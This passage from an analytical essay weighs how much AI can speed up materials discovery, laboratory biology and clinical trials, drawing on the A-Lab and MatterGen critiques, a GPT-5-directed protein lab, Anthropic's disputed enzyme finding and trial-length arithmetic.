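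They found the overall compositions credible and expected the list to contain some real novelties, though they had yet to find a striking one. Most of the faults they identified are faults of reasoning. A program could drop the rarest radioactive elements, treat similar metals as interchangeable and search the literature for matching structures. It could also calculate the effects of disorder, though that takes far more computing. So better automated researchers should be able to make the list much shorter and better without any experiments.

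### The A-Lab and its critics

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California is a self-driving laboratory, where software chooses experiments and robots carry them out. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. *Nature* published the paper on the same day as the GNoME paper, and Merchant and Cubuk co-authored both.

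For each target, a model trained on published recipes suggested up to five sets of ingredients, and another model chose a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them, ground up the product and measured it with X-rays. If less than half of the product was the target, the software tried other recipes.

The trouble arose in the X-ray step. A crystal scatters X-rays at particular angles, which gives a pattern of peaks. To identify a powder, chemists calculate the pattern of a proposed structure and adjust the structure until its pattern matches the measured one. But similar crystals can have almost identical patterns, and a mixture of known substances can resemble a new one.

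Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through the patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They counted 36 compounds claimed as full successes, of which 35 had at least one of these problems.

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the metals were in the predicted order, where a disordered version was already known | 24 |
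| A very poor match between the measured pattern and the claimed structure | 18 |
| A fitted structure that differed from the predicted one | 8 |
| A correctly identified compound that was already in the database of known crystals | 3 |

In Mg₃NiO₄, for example, magnesium and nickel were predicted to take up separate positions. That would have produced an extra peak in the diffraction pattern at about 21 degrees, but there wasn't one. The atomic spacing matched that of a random three-to-one blend of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, a kind of mixture chemists have studied for years. Five other products were probably lead–antimony compounds known since the 1980s.

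Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group, defended the results but conceded, in a reply reported by VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, that a person could fit the X-ray patterns better. In a formal correction two years later, *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) explained that by "novel" they had meant new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reanalysed the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. The paper is now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* and reports success on 36 of 57 targets. These are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined.

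Some disagreement remains about what was in the samples. The reanalysis is probably more reliable, because outside reviewers checked it, while Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs. But the two groups also define success differently. Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while a chemist might call the same material a known blend. In the correction, they don't claim that any of the 36 was new to science, so the claim of rapid discovery is no longer supported.

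The 2026 review *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* still repeats the old figure for the A-Lab, 41 new compounds out of 58, while Dairaghi (2026), in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, says only that some of the lab's compounds may be new to science.

### What the A-Lab did show

Robots can test recipes quickly, even if the materials they make are already known. The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day, and 30 per cent of them produced their target. At its rate of 57 targets every 17 days, one A-Lab would need about 310 years to try all of GNoME's 381,000 stable crystals, while 300 working in parallel could do it in about a year.

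The software also kept a record of which pairs of ingredients reacted and what they formed, so it could avoid testing recipes whose outcomes it could infer. This cut the number of possible recipes by up to 80 per cent.

Most of the failures had physical causes. Of the 17 targets the A-Lab couldn't make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. Such reactions often need higher temperatures, longer heating, or a pause to regrind the powder, which the robots couldn't do on their own. When people reground some of the samples and heated them further, two more targets formed. von Rohr (2024), in *The Changing Landscape of Materials Discovery*, argues for modest improvements of this kind, such as fully automatic grinding.

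The targets' calculated stability gave little guidance about which ones the A-Lab could make. Stability could still matter over a wider range, since all the targets were on or very near the hull. But once a crystal has passed GNoME's kind of test, its distance from the hull is little help in predicting how hard it will be to make.

### The same mistake in a newer system

In January 2025 Microsoft presented MatterGen, which generates crystals with requested properties instead of filtering a long list of candidates. To demonstrate it, its developers predicted a hard compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, TaCr₂O₆, then made a disordered version and measured its stiffness. This went further than GNoME because it included synthesis and measurement as well as prediction.

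However, Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the sample was essentially a compound first reported in 1971 and already in MatterGen's training data. The older compound is also slightly stiffer, at 181 gigapascals compared with 169. The published analysis had assumed that the atoms in the crystal don't vibrate, which is impossible and distorted the estimate of its tantalum content. Juelsholt's own fit gives a composition closer to the 1971 compound than to the predicted one.

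Juelsholt worked from the published X-ray data without remaking the sample, and he acknowledges that his own estimate of the composition could be wrong too. Nobody had reported the exact predicted proportions before, so whether the material counts as new depends on the definition. He also couldn't match MatterGen's other public predictions to known compounds, apart from some iron oxides that the developers had already flagged. Still, three prominent projects had trouble with disorder between 2023 and 2025, even though MatterGen's developers knew about the problem. Juelsholt concludes that people still have to inspect each prediction, which removes much of the gain in speed. That would change if AI systems learned to do the inspection well, and he thinks AI is a promising way to reduce the computing needed to calculate disorder.

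### From a crystal to a product

Even a new and correctly identified crystal is a long way from a product. The times below are rough, and the later ones vary widely between industries.

| Stage | What has to happen | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Find a recipe that gives a reasonably pure sample | Days with robots, often months by hand |
| Measured property | Build a test device, run it and see how it degrades | Days for a first result, months for durability |
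| Scale-up | Go from grams to tonnes, at an acceptable cost and purity | Years |
| Qualification | Show customers or regulators that the material is reliable in the product | Months to many years |

Durability tests are hard to shorten. If a battery takes two hours to charge and discharge, a thousand cycles take about 12 weeks. Engineers can speed up ageing with heat or harsher use, but they then have to show that the results predict normal wear. Scaling up production brings problems that hardly matter in a laboratory, such as where to get the ingredients. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* notes that the supply of rare earths such as neodymium and dysprosium is highly concentrated and exposed to politics.

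When the US government launched its Materials Genome Initiative in 2011, it put the usual time from initial research to first use at 10 to 20 years. Lithium cobalt oxide fits this range. John Goodenough's group showed in 1980 that it worked as a battery electrode, and Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991. Chemists had already described the compound in the 1950s, so an AI that predicted stable crystals would have saved no time. Cheetham and Seshadri say most breakthroughs in materials have come from exploring compounds that chemists already knew. If so, an AI that finds new uses for known compounds may be worth more than one that predicts new compounds.

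By Amdahl's law, if a material takes 15 years to reach its first use and AI saves two years on finding and first making it, development goes only 1.15 times as fast. For a larger gain, AI would have to shorten the later stages, for example by choosing candidates that are easy to manufacture or by predicting which ones will degrade.

### The Toner-Rodgers paper

For a few months, one study seemed to show that AI was already speeding up this whole path. Late in 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large American company that had supposedly given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials, with teams starting at different times. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents, and product innovation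 rose by 17 per cent. The best scientists gained most, which the paper attributed to their skill at judging the AI's suggestions.

MIT disavowed the paper in May 2025, saying it had no confidence in the origin or reliability of the data or in the research itself, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. None of its figures can now support a conclusion about AI in materials research, including the finding about judgement, which had looked like direct evidence that selecting ideas becomes the scarce skill once generating them is easy. The episode isn't evidence that such tools fail, but it removed what had seemed to be the best measurement of the extent to which faster discovery leads to new products, which the GNoME and A-Lab papers don't measure.

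### What laboratories have made and measured

The strongest physical results come from improving known materials. According to *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, Christoph Brabec and colleagues built a system that varied ten settings in the production of perovskite solar cells, which use a crystal that manufacturers can deposit from solution. Its cells turned more than 23 per cent of the light into electricity. Another of the group's systems can make and measure an estimated 216 thin-film devices in a working day. Both systems produce working devices with a measured property, which are closer to practical use than anything on GNoME's list. However, the group reported its own results, and high initial efficiency doesn't show that a cell will last for decades on a roof.

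In Japan, a system called dLab has made thin films of lithium cobalt oxide without human direction, according to Hatakeyama-Sato, Nishida and colleagues (2025) in *Perspective on Utilizing Foundation Models for Laboratory Automation in Materials Research*. Sony put the same compound into batteries in 1991, so the achievement is the automation rather than the material.

Companies and governments are now investing in laboratories that would both predict new materials and make them. Cubuk left DeepMind and co-founded Periodic Labs, which announced $300 million in funding in September 2025 to build AI scientists with their own laboratories. That November the US government started the Genesis Mission, in which the Department of Energy is to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and robotic laboratories. Google DeepMind said in December that it would open an automated materials laboratory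 in Britain in 2026. These announcements show that well-informed people expect experiments to be the bottleneck, but they aren't evidence that anyone has produced a useful new material. That would require a sample that outsiders can identify and test.

More automated laboratories would raise throughput, but they may not be flexible enough for much of materials research. Hatakeyama-Sato and colleagues note that most automated systems only optimise variables within a fixed procedure, such as the proportions of a mixture. Procedures change often in exploratory research, so an expensive machine that can follow only one is hard to justify. They hope that general-purpose robots will eventually handle ordinary laboratory equipment as people do. Until then, AI will probably speed up materials research most where repeating the same few steps thousands of times, with small changes, can lead to improvements.

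## How far can laboratory biology be hurried?

Biologists can hand much of their work to robots, as the chemists at the A-Lab did, but they still have to wait for cells and animals to grow. A biology project also involves plenty of other waiting, such as the days a sample spends in the post or in a queue for a machine, and automation can remove much of it. The possible speed-up therefore depends on what share of a project's waiting comes from the organism.

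### What sets the pace

The bacterium *E. coli*, which biologists use for much of their routine work, divides about every 20 minutes in a rich broth. Common human cell lines take about a day. A biologist who has altered the DNA of one cell and needs a million copies must wait for about 20 doublings, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. That takes about seven hours with the bacteria and nearly three weeks with the human cells.

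The durations below are typical laboratory values, and they vary with the species and the method.

| Step | Rough duration | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Cells produce a protein | Overnight in bacteria, several days in mammalian cells | Organism |
| Mice produce a new generation that can breed | 9 to 11 weeks | Organism |
| A tumour grows in a mouse | Weeks to months | Organism |
| Mice die of old age | 2 to 3 years | Organism |
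| Ordered DNA arrives | Days to weeks | Supplier and post |
| A sample waits for an instrument | Hours to weeks | Laboratory |
| Someone prepares solutions and loads plates | Hours | Laboratory |

Biologists can sometimes save time by choosing a faster organism. *Vibrio natriegens*, a marine bacterium, divides in about ten minutes, half the time *E. coli* needs. Nematode worms live for two or three weeks, so a study of ageing can finish in a month or two in worms instead of three years in mice. But worms are much less like people than mice are, and a drug that works in them may well fail in mammals. Using a faster organism therefore shortens each test but can add more rounds of testing later.

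The other delays can be large. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Konstantin Hebenstreit and colleagues at the Medical University of Vienna describe a protein-engineering project that took six months in an automated laboratory, including shipping delays. The project's team thought that better planning could have cut this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. If that is right, the biology itself accounted for less than a tenth of the six months.

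### An estimate for a whole project

In August 2025, Hebenstreit's team published an estimate of how much AI could speed up biomedical research as people now do it. The team divides a project into nine tasks: synthesising knowledge, generating hypotheses, designing experiments, getting ethics approval and permits, running the experiments, analysing data, interpreting results, writing the manuscript and getting it published. Only running the experiments counts as physical.

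The team then searched the literature up to March 2025 and collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. Most were either below 3× or much higher, above 10× for physical tasks and above 50× for cognitive ones. The team based its realistic estimate for the AI systems of the time on the low group, choosing 2× for both kinds of task. It used the high group to estimate what future systems might achieve, which was 25× for physical tasks and 100× for cognitive ones.

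Hebenstreit and colleagues put these factors into a formula much like Amdahl's law:

total research time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration factor) + non-compressible time

Their example is a three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work. Three of the physical months are spent waiting for biological processes, and that time stays fixed.

| What speeds up | Project length | Overall speed-up |
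|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 months | 1× |
| Cognitive and physical work, both 2× | 19.5 months | 1.8× |
| Physical work only, 25× | 27.4 months | 1.3× |
| Cognitive work only, 100× | 12.2 months | 3× |
| Cognitive work 100× and physical work 25× | 3.6 months | 10× |

In the last row, biological waiting takes up three of the 3.6 months. Even if all the other work took no time, the speed-up would be only 12×.

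The three months are an assumption, and the estimated speed-up depends heavily on them. Researchers the team later surveyed reported projects averaging 72 months, with about 52 months of cognitive work and 20 of physical work. If a quarter of the physical time was biological waiting, as in the example, the same formula gives a speed-up of about 12×. The speed-up falls to 6.6× if half was waiting, and to 3.5× if all of it was. In the mouse ageing study, waiting for the animals to die took about as long as the team's whole example project.

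The formula also counts ethics approval and publication as cognitive tasks, although some of the time they take is spent waiting. Average times for ethics approval range from 50 to 138 days. One study found that peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spent only about six hours on each review per round. A hundredfold speed-up would return the reviews in little more than a day. AI could probably read a paper that fast, but journals and ethics committees would have to agree to rely on it. Slow publication needn't hold up the next experiment, since scientists can share results before review.

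### What eight researchers thought

Hebenstreit's team used an online questionnaire to ask eight biomedical researchers whether the 100× and 25× figures were plausible for their own projects. The researchers had led projects published in prominent journals such as *Nature* and *Immunity*.

All seven who answered the question about experiment design thought the figure was too high. Seven of eight said the same about running experiments, and seven of eight about generating hypotheses. They were more open to large gains in paperwork, with four of seven finding the figure plausible for ethics approval and four of eight for writing manuscripts. All eight rated the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time, and another that an experiment measuring effects after three months has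 to run for three months.

Eight people are too few to represent biomedical researchers in general. Their doubts about laboratory work deserve more weight than their doubts about hypotheses, because they know from experience how long their experiments take but could only guess what hypotheses a future AI might produce.

### Weak baselines

Some of the speed-ups behind the 25× and 100× figures rest on weak comparisons. A company that runs an automated laboratory claimed it could generate publishable data 90 times as fast as usual. A PhD student reported repeating years of earlier work in one week, which gives a figure of about 100×. But repeating work is much easier than doing it the first time, when nobody knows which attempts will fail. An AI system wrote Wikipedia-style articles in 8 minutes, and the team compared this with the 10 to 40 hours that human editors said they needed.

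Other figures don't separate throughput from latency. A robot chemist ran 688 experiments in eight days. Each would have taken about half a day by hand, so the speed-up was about 40×. But the robot handled 16 samples at a time, so it finished a batch roughly every four and a half hours, and any one sample probably reached its result little sooner than it would have by hand. The robot gained by working on many samples at once and through the night. It and several of the other machines behind the physical estimate were also doing chemistry, so they didn't have to wait for cells.

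Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge many of these weaknesses, including the difference between speed and throughput. They also leave out two changes that could matter more than any of their factors: replacing experiments with simulations, and using AI to choose experiments so well that fewer are needed. Either could shorten the three months that dominate their example. The 10× is therefore a rough estimate of how much faster today's kind of project could go if its biological waiting stayed the same, rather than a forecast or an upper limit.

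### A laboratory that GPT-5 directed

Self-driving laboratories can remove many of the delays that organisms don't cause. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues at OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected OpenAI's model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston.

They wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. In this method, biologists break cells open and use the machinery inside to make a protein in a tube or well, so there are no living cells to keep growing. The test protein glows green, which means that a machine can measure how much of it there is from its brightness. A round of the experiment went like this:

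1. GPT-5 designed mixtures of ingredients for plastic plates with 384 tiny wells. Each plate had room for 78 mixtures in four copies, plus controls.
2. A program checked that the robots could physically carry out each design, for instance that it used volumes they could dispense.
3. Other software turned the design into instructions for the instruments. Robot arms and a track moved the plates from one instrument to the next.
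4. Dispensers added the ingredients, and the plates incubated for about 20 hours.
5. A reader measured the green light, and software sent the yields to GPT-5, which analysed them, wrote notebook entries and designed the next round.

People prepared the ingredients and loaded and unloaded the machines.

The laboratory ran six rounds in six months and tested 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives higher totals of more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27 per cent more protein per litre. These costs cover the ingredients, not the robots or the staff.

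GPT-5 clearly contributed useful ideas. It suggested several ingredients that had been important to the previous record, and did so before it had seen the preprint describing them. But staff contributed a lot. In the first round, copies of the same mixture often gave very different yields, so staff changed some of the stock solutions until the robots could dispense them accurately. Performance jumped in the fourth round, after GPT-5 was given internet access, data-analysis tools and the preprint. Staff had also just improved the cell extract and the DNA template, so it's hard to tell how much of the jump came from GPT-5's reasoning.

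The robots' tests also differed from the one that set the record. The cheapest mixture yielded 3.04 grams per litre in small tubes that people filled by hand, but only 0.29 in the robots' plates, probably because less oxygen reached it there. A laboratory that tests thousands of mixtures in tiny wells can therefore choose the wrong one if the product will eventually be made in a larger container. OpenAI also notes that the experiment covered only one protein and one cell-free system.

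The timing may be the most useful result for predicting speed-ups. The six 20-hour incubations took five days in total, less than 3 per cent of the six months. The rest presumably went on running plates in batches, preparing and ordering ingredients, fixing problems and waiting for busy machines. OpenAI says that once GPT-5 had the preprint and the tools, it took three rounds and two months to set the record, or about 20 days per round. A laboratory with enough free machines and all its ingredients in stock might have finished six rounds in a couple of weeks, more than ten times as fast.

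So a physical speed-up of 10× or more looks possible for this kind of biology, even without a better model than GPT-5. Such a laboratory would speed up experiments on living animals far less. If each of the six rounds had required a three-month wait for tumours to grow in mice, the project would have taken at least a year and a half, however good the robots were.

### The enzyme system that Claude found

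In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery in which the thinking was very fast. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes early results from a biology group that the company formed that spring. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

The group asked Claude to search a large DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents searched for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes, and picked out 20 for a closer look. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a series of short DNA repeats beside one of these genes and a gene for an unknown protein. Anthropic named the system ART.

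Anthropic estimates that the search would have taken an expert weeks to months. The agents were about 35 times as fast if an expert would have needed one month, and about 100 times as fast if three. That is close to the Vienna team's figure for cognitive tasks, but it has the same weakness, since Anthropic doesn't appear to have timed an expert on the same search.

Human scientists then did all the laboratory work. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, they reanalysed data from a 2022 experiment on an infected bacterium and found that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules. They then put the repeats into *E. coli* and saw small RNAs again. They haven't shown that the enzyme is active, that it uses these RNAs to make DNA, or what the system does for the virus. Amodei called the finding preliminary, though he said it might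 be a new gene-editing mechanism.

Within days a group at the University of Copenhagen said it had already made the same discovery. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had been studying the system for four years and had shared its research with Claude. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist in the group, says in elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* that the group identified the sequences and their RNAs in 2022 but hadn't published them. Claude had access to his thesis draft, the group's shared folders and emails with collaborators. He has no proof that Anthropic's search drew on any of this, and Anthropic denies that it did.

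Mestre thinks the search probably relied on more existing knowledge and human guidance than Anthropic's account suggests. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, who notes that four of the Anthropic paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Experts in the field can save an AI a lot of time just by telling it which family of enzymes to search.

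Claude's 21 hours cover one search, while the Copenhagen group's four years include characterising the system and writing a doctoral thesis, so the ratio between them (more than 1,600) doesn't measure a speed-up. By Mestre's account, his group found the sequences near the start of that period. If it had published them in 2022, other laboratories could have spent the next four years finding out what the sequences do. Keeping them private may have delayed the field more than the search did.

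CRISPR's history shows how much work can remain after someone notices a pattern. Biologists first reported its odd repeats in 1987 and turned it into a gene-editing tool in 2012, and regulators first approved a treatment based on it in 2023. This could have taken less than 36 years, because hardly anyone worked on the repeats at first. An AI that could read all the relevant papers might have recognised the repeats' importance much sooner. But it would still have needed experiments to learn how the system cuts DNA, and the treatment would still have needed testing in patients.

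Existing databases can't supply all of that knowledge. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* points out that such data can help researchers discard weak hypotheses but generally show correlations, not causes. To learn what ART does, someone has to switch off its genes or change its repeats and see what happens. The search produced about 3,500 candidate systems in less than a day, so if laboratory capacity stays the same, faster searches will mostly lengthen the queue for experiments.

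Laboratory capacity can grow, and some measurements have become much cheaper. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude. But sequencing repeats the same steps for every sample, which is rarely possible in work on an unfamiliar enzyme or in exploratory work on materials. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN that biology will need robots that can do the fiddly, one-off tasks a good student does almost by instinct, and that from what he has seen "we aren't really close".

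## How short could clinical trials become?

Testing whether a drug that works in cells and mice also works in people usually takes longer than all the laboratory work before it. According to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026), the median time from first human trial to approval was 10 years in 2025. AI could shorten this period by supplying better drugs to test or by helping run trials more efficiently.

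### Where the ten years go

| Stage | Main question | Average length | Rough chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Is the drug safe, and at what dose? | 2.3 years | 50% |
| Phase II | Does it seem to work in patients? | 3.6 years | 30% |
| Phase III | Does it work in a large comparison? | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Review | Do regulators accept the evidence? | 1.3 years | 90% |

The lengths come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* and add up to 10.5 years. The chances are rounded industry averages from the 2010s, and together they give a drug entering Phase I about an 8 per cent chance of approval. Other estimates are close. pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling* reports a fall from 10.4 per cent in 2014 to 6.7 per cent.

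Only part of this time is spent waiting for patients' bodies to respond. A Phase III trial that treats each patient for a year might take 16 months to recruit. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) puts the typical figure for 2025 at 16.3 months, up from 14.9 the year before. The last patient to join then needs a year of treatment. If the analysis takes three months and the review 16, the total is 47 months. Even if everything except the treatment took no time, the 12 months of treatment would remain, so this stage would go only 3.9 times as fast. For a disease in which outcomes take three years to appear, the total would be 71 months, and the stage could go at most about twice as fast.

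Drugs also wait between trials while companies raise money, plan the next study and decide whether to continue. These gaps grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Partly as a result, the total time rose from 8.9 years to 10 in one year. AI could do much of the planning and paperwork, but so far the gaps are getting longer.

### How many patients, for how long?

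Many large trials have to wait for a certain number of outcome events, such as heart attacks or fractures. If 10,000 people join a trial and none of them has a heart attack, the researchers can't tell whether the drug prevents heart attacks. When a trial compares two equal groups, the number of events it needs is about

4 × 7.85 / (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio, the rate of events among people who take the drug divided by the rate among people who don't, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 per cent risk of a false positive if the drug does nothing.

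A trial of a drug that cuts the risk by 20 per cent (a hazard ratio of 0.8) needs about 630 events to detect the effect, while a trial of a drug that halves the risk needs about 65. If one person in 100 has an event each year, averaged over both groups, the first trial needs 63,000 person-years of follow-up and the second needs 6,500.

| Trial | Person-years | Patients | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
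| Drug cuts risk by 20% | 63,000 | 10,000 | 6.3 years |
| Same drug, twice the patients | 63,000 | 20,000 | 3.2 years |
| Same drug, patients at five times the risk | 12,600 | 10,000 | 1.3 years |
| Drug halves risk | 6,500 | 10,000 | 8 months |

Doubling the number of patients halves the follow-up time, but recruiting them takes longer unless more hospitals join. Testing the stronger drug saves far more time and could also require fewer patients.

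Researchers can sometimes use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that replaces the outcome that matters to patients. An osteoporosis trial might measure bone density instead of waiting for fractures. The trial then lasts only as long as the measurement takes to change, and every patient provides useful data, including those who never break a bone. The same formula now gives the number of people needed, with the drug's effect in standard deviations replacing ln HR. For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the trial needs about 785 people.

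Without a surrogate endpoint, Phase III osteoporosis trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion, according to Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026).

None of these methods removes the delay before a slow disease responds. The formula assumes that the drug has its full effect from the first day. With 630,000 patients, the weaker drug's trial would reach 630 events in about five weeks, but if the drug takes two years to start working, the two groups would have about the same number of events and the drug would wrongly appear to do nothing. A stronger drug that starts slowly has the same problem, and a short trial of any drug will miss side effects that appear only after years of use.

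A surrogate helps only if it changes before the disease does and reliably predicts the outcome. Researchers have to establish that reliability by following patients to the outcome. In the late 1980s, a large trial called CAST found that two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats increased deaths among heart-attack patients. Doctors had been prescribing such drugs because they reasonably assumed that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer deaths.

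### Would better drugs make trials faster?

Amodei expects trials to get faster mainly because AI will design better drugs. He argues that trials are slow in large part because they have to evaluate drugs that barely work, such as cancer drugs that add a few months of life. The event formula supports this argument, since a trial of a drug that halves the risk needs about a tenth as many events as a trial of one that cuts it by a fifth.

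Amodei cites the COVID-19 vaccines as a precedent. They took an average of seven months from the start of trials to emergency authorisation, according to *Global Trends in R&D* (2021). The median for vaccines approved in the previous five years was 9 years and 4 months, about 16 times as long. He thinks regulators could arguably have approved the mRNA vaccines in about two months.

The Covid vaccines had advantages that most drugs lack. They protected people within weeks, and the virus was spreading so quickly that cases accumulated within months. In Pfizer and BioNTech's trial of about 43,000 people, 170 had fallen ill with Covid by the main analysis, only eight of them vaccinated. Companies also overlapped the trial phases and began manufacturing before they had results, while governments carried much of the financial risk. Governments could support other drugs in the same way, but they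 couldn't make a slow disease progress faster.

Teslo, who co-founded a project to make trials cheaper and faster, objects that Amodei confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. Her main example is osteoporosis. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after the menopause, so tests on them are unusually good at predicting whether a drug will work. Osteoporosis drugs pass Phase III 83.7 per cent of the time, compared with 57.8 per cent for all diseases. But the trials are so large and slow that only two candidates remain in late-stage development.

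Teslo is right that a trial doesn't get shorter just because its drug is more likely to work. But a larger treatment effect does shorten a trial, and her example doesn't contradict this. Amodei's argument therefore requires AI to find drugs that help patients much more than today's do, which is harder than getting a larger share of ordinary drugs through their trials.

### Eroom's law

Earlier improvements in research tools didn't give companies more drugs for their money. In 2012, Jack Scannell and three colleagues found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this pattern Eroom's law, after Moore's law spelled backwards. During that time, chemists had learned to make and screen compounds far faster, and DNA sequencing had become vastly cheaper. The decline seems to have stopped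 around 2010, as Scannell and others reported in 2020, although OpenAI still says in a policy paper that drug development costs double roughly every nine years.

Scannell's group suggested several causes. A new drug has to improve on older ones, many of which are now good and cheap. Regulators tend to ask for more evidence after each safety failure. Companies also spent too freely and relied too much on screening huge numbers of molecules.

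Scannell later put more weight on the quality of disease models, the cells and animals that stand in for patients. In 2016 he and Jim Bosley argued that a model's predictive validity, how closely its results correlate with those in people, can matter more than how many compounds researchers screen with it.

Suppose the true quality of candidate drugs follows a bell curve, and a laboratory tests 1,000 candidates in a model whose scores have a correlation of 0.3 with true quality, then picks the one that scores best. On average, its choice will be 0.97 standard deviations better than a typical candidate. Screening 100 times as many candidates would raise this to 1.32. Improving the correlation to 0.4 instead would raise it almost as much, to 1.30.

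Many disease models do predict badly. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reviewed 1,257 rodent studies of treatments for acute injuries and identified 83 drugs that had reached human trials and had a clear regulatory outcome. Only three were new drugs that won approval for the use the researchers had tested. Another 29 had approval for a different use, but these included statins and other drugs that doctors already prescribed widely. The osteoporosis rats, by contrast, predict well, and the high success rate in that disease is what we would expect from Scannell's argument.

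So an AI that proposes a hundred times as many molecules may help less than one that predicts somewhat better how drugs behave in people. But better predictions probably require more human data. Teslo points out that most AI systems for drug development learn mainly from data on cells and animals, and that human data comes from trials, which take time. She therefore wants many more small, early trials, mainly to learn how drugs behave in the body.

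### What AI-designed drugs have done in patients

The best-known test so far is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which the lungs gradually scar. Insilico used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a phase 2a trial, a small early test in patients. For 12 weeks, 71 people in China received either a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about equally common in all four groups.

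The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can forcibly breathe out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in people on the highest once-daily dose and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in those on placebo. These averages are very uncertain because each group had only about 18 people. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the drug and from −116.1 to 75.6 mL for the placebo. By a rough calculation, the difference between the groups narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

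Results from another drug for the same disease are a reason to be cautious about 12-week gains. In its Phase II trial, nerandomilast kept lung function stable for 12 weeks. When Richeldi, Azuma and colleagues (2025) tested it in 1,177 patients for 52 weeks, it slowed the decline in lung function but didn't stop it. Patients on the higher dose lost 114.7 mL, compared with 183.5 mL for those on placebo.

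Rentosertib is now in a Phase III trial that will compare it with placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks (Insilico Medicine, *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026). The main measure is how much lung capacity patients lose in a year, and the trial will run at 47 Chinese centres, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. The first patient received a dose in September 2026, more than a year after the Phase IIa results came out, so the wait between the trials was longer than the treatment will last.

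The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects the drug to take three to four years from the start of Phase III to approval under favourable conditions, which would mean approval in late 2029 or 2030 (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The drug entered human trials around the end of 2021, so its clinical development would take about eight years, not much less than the industry median of ten. Almost all the time that AI has clearly saved came before the trials.

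Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compares drugs that small companies developed with and without AI. Those developed with AI passed Phase I 75 per cent of the time, substantially more often than the others, but did about as well as the others in Phase II. Too few had completed Phase III to compare. The number of drugs was small, and companies that use AI may differ from their competitors in other ways.

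This pattern makes sense if AI is better at designing safe molecules with good drug-like properties than at choosing targets. Most of the companies used AI to design a molecule for a target that biologists already knew. Phase I mainly tests whether people tolerate the molecule, while Phase II is the first real test of whether acting on the target helps patients. If Phase I success rose from 50 to 75 per cent and the later rates stayed the same, a drug's overall chance of approval would rise from about 8 to 12 per cent. Companies would get about 50 per cent more drugs from the same number of candidates, but each drug would still take as long as before.

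### Changing how trials work

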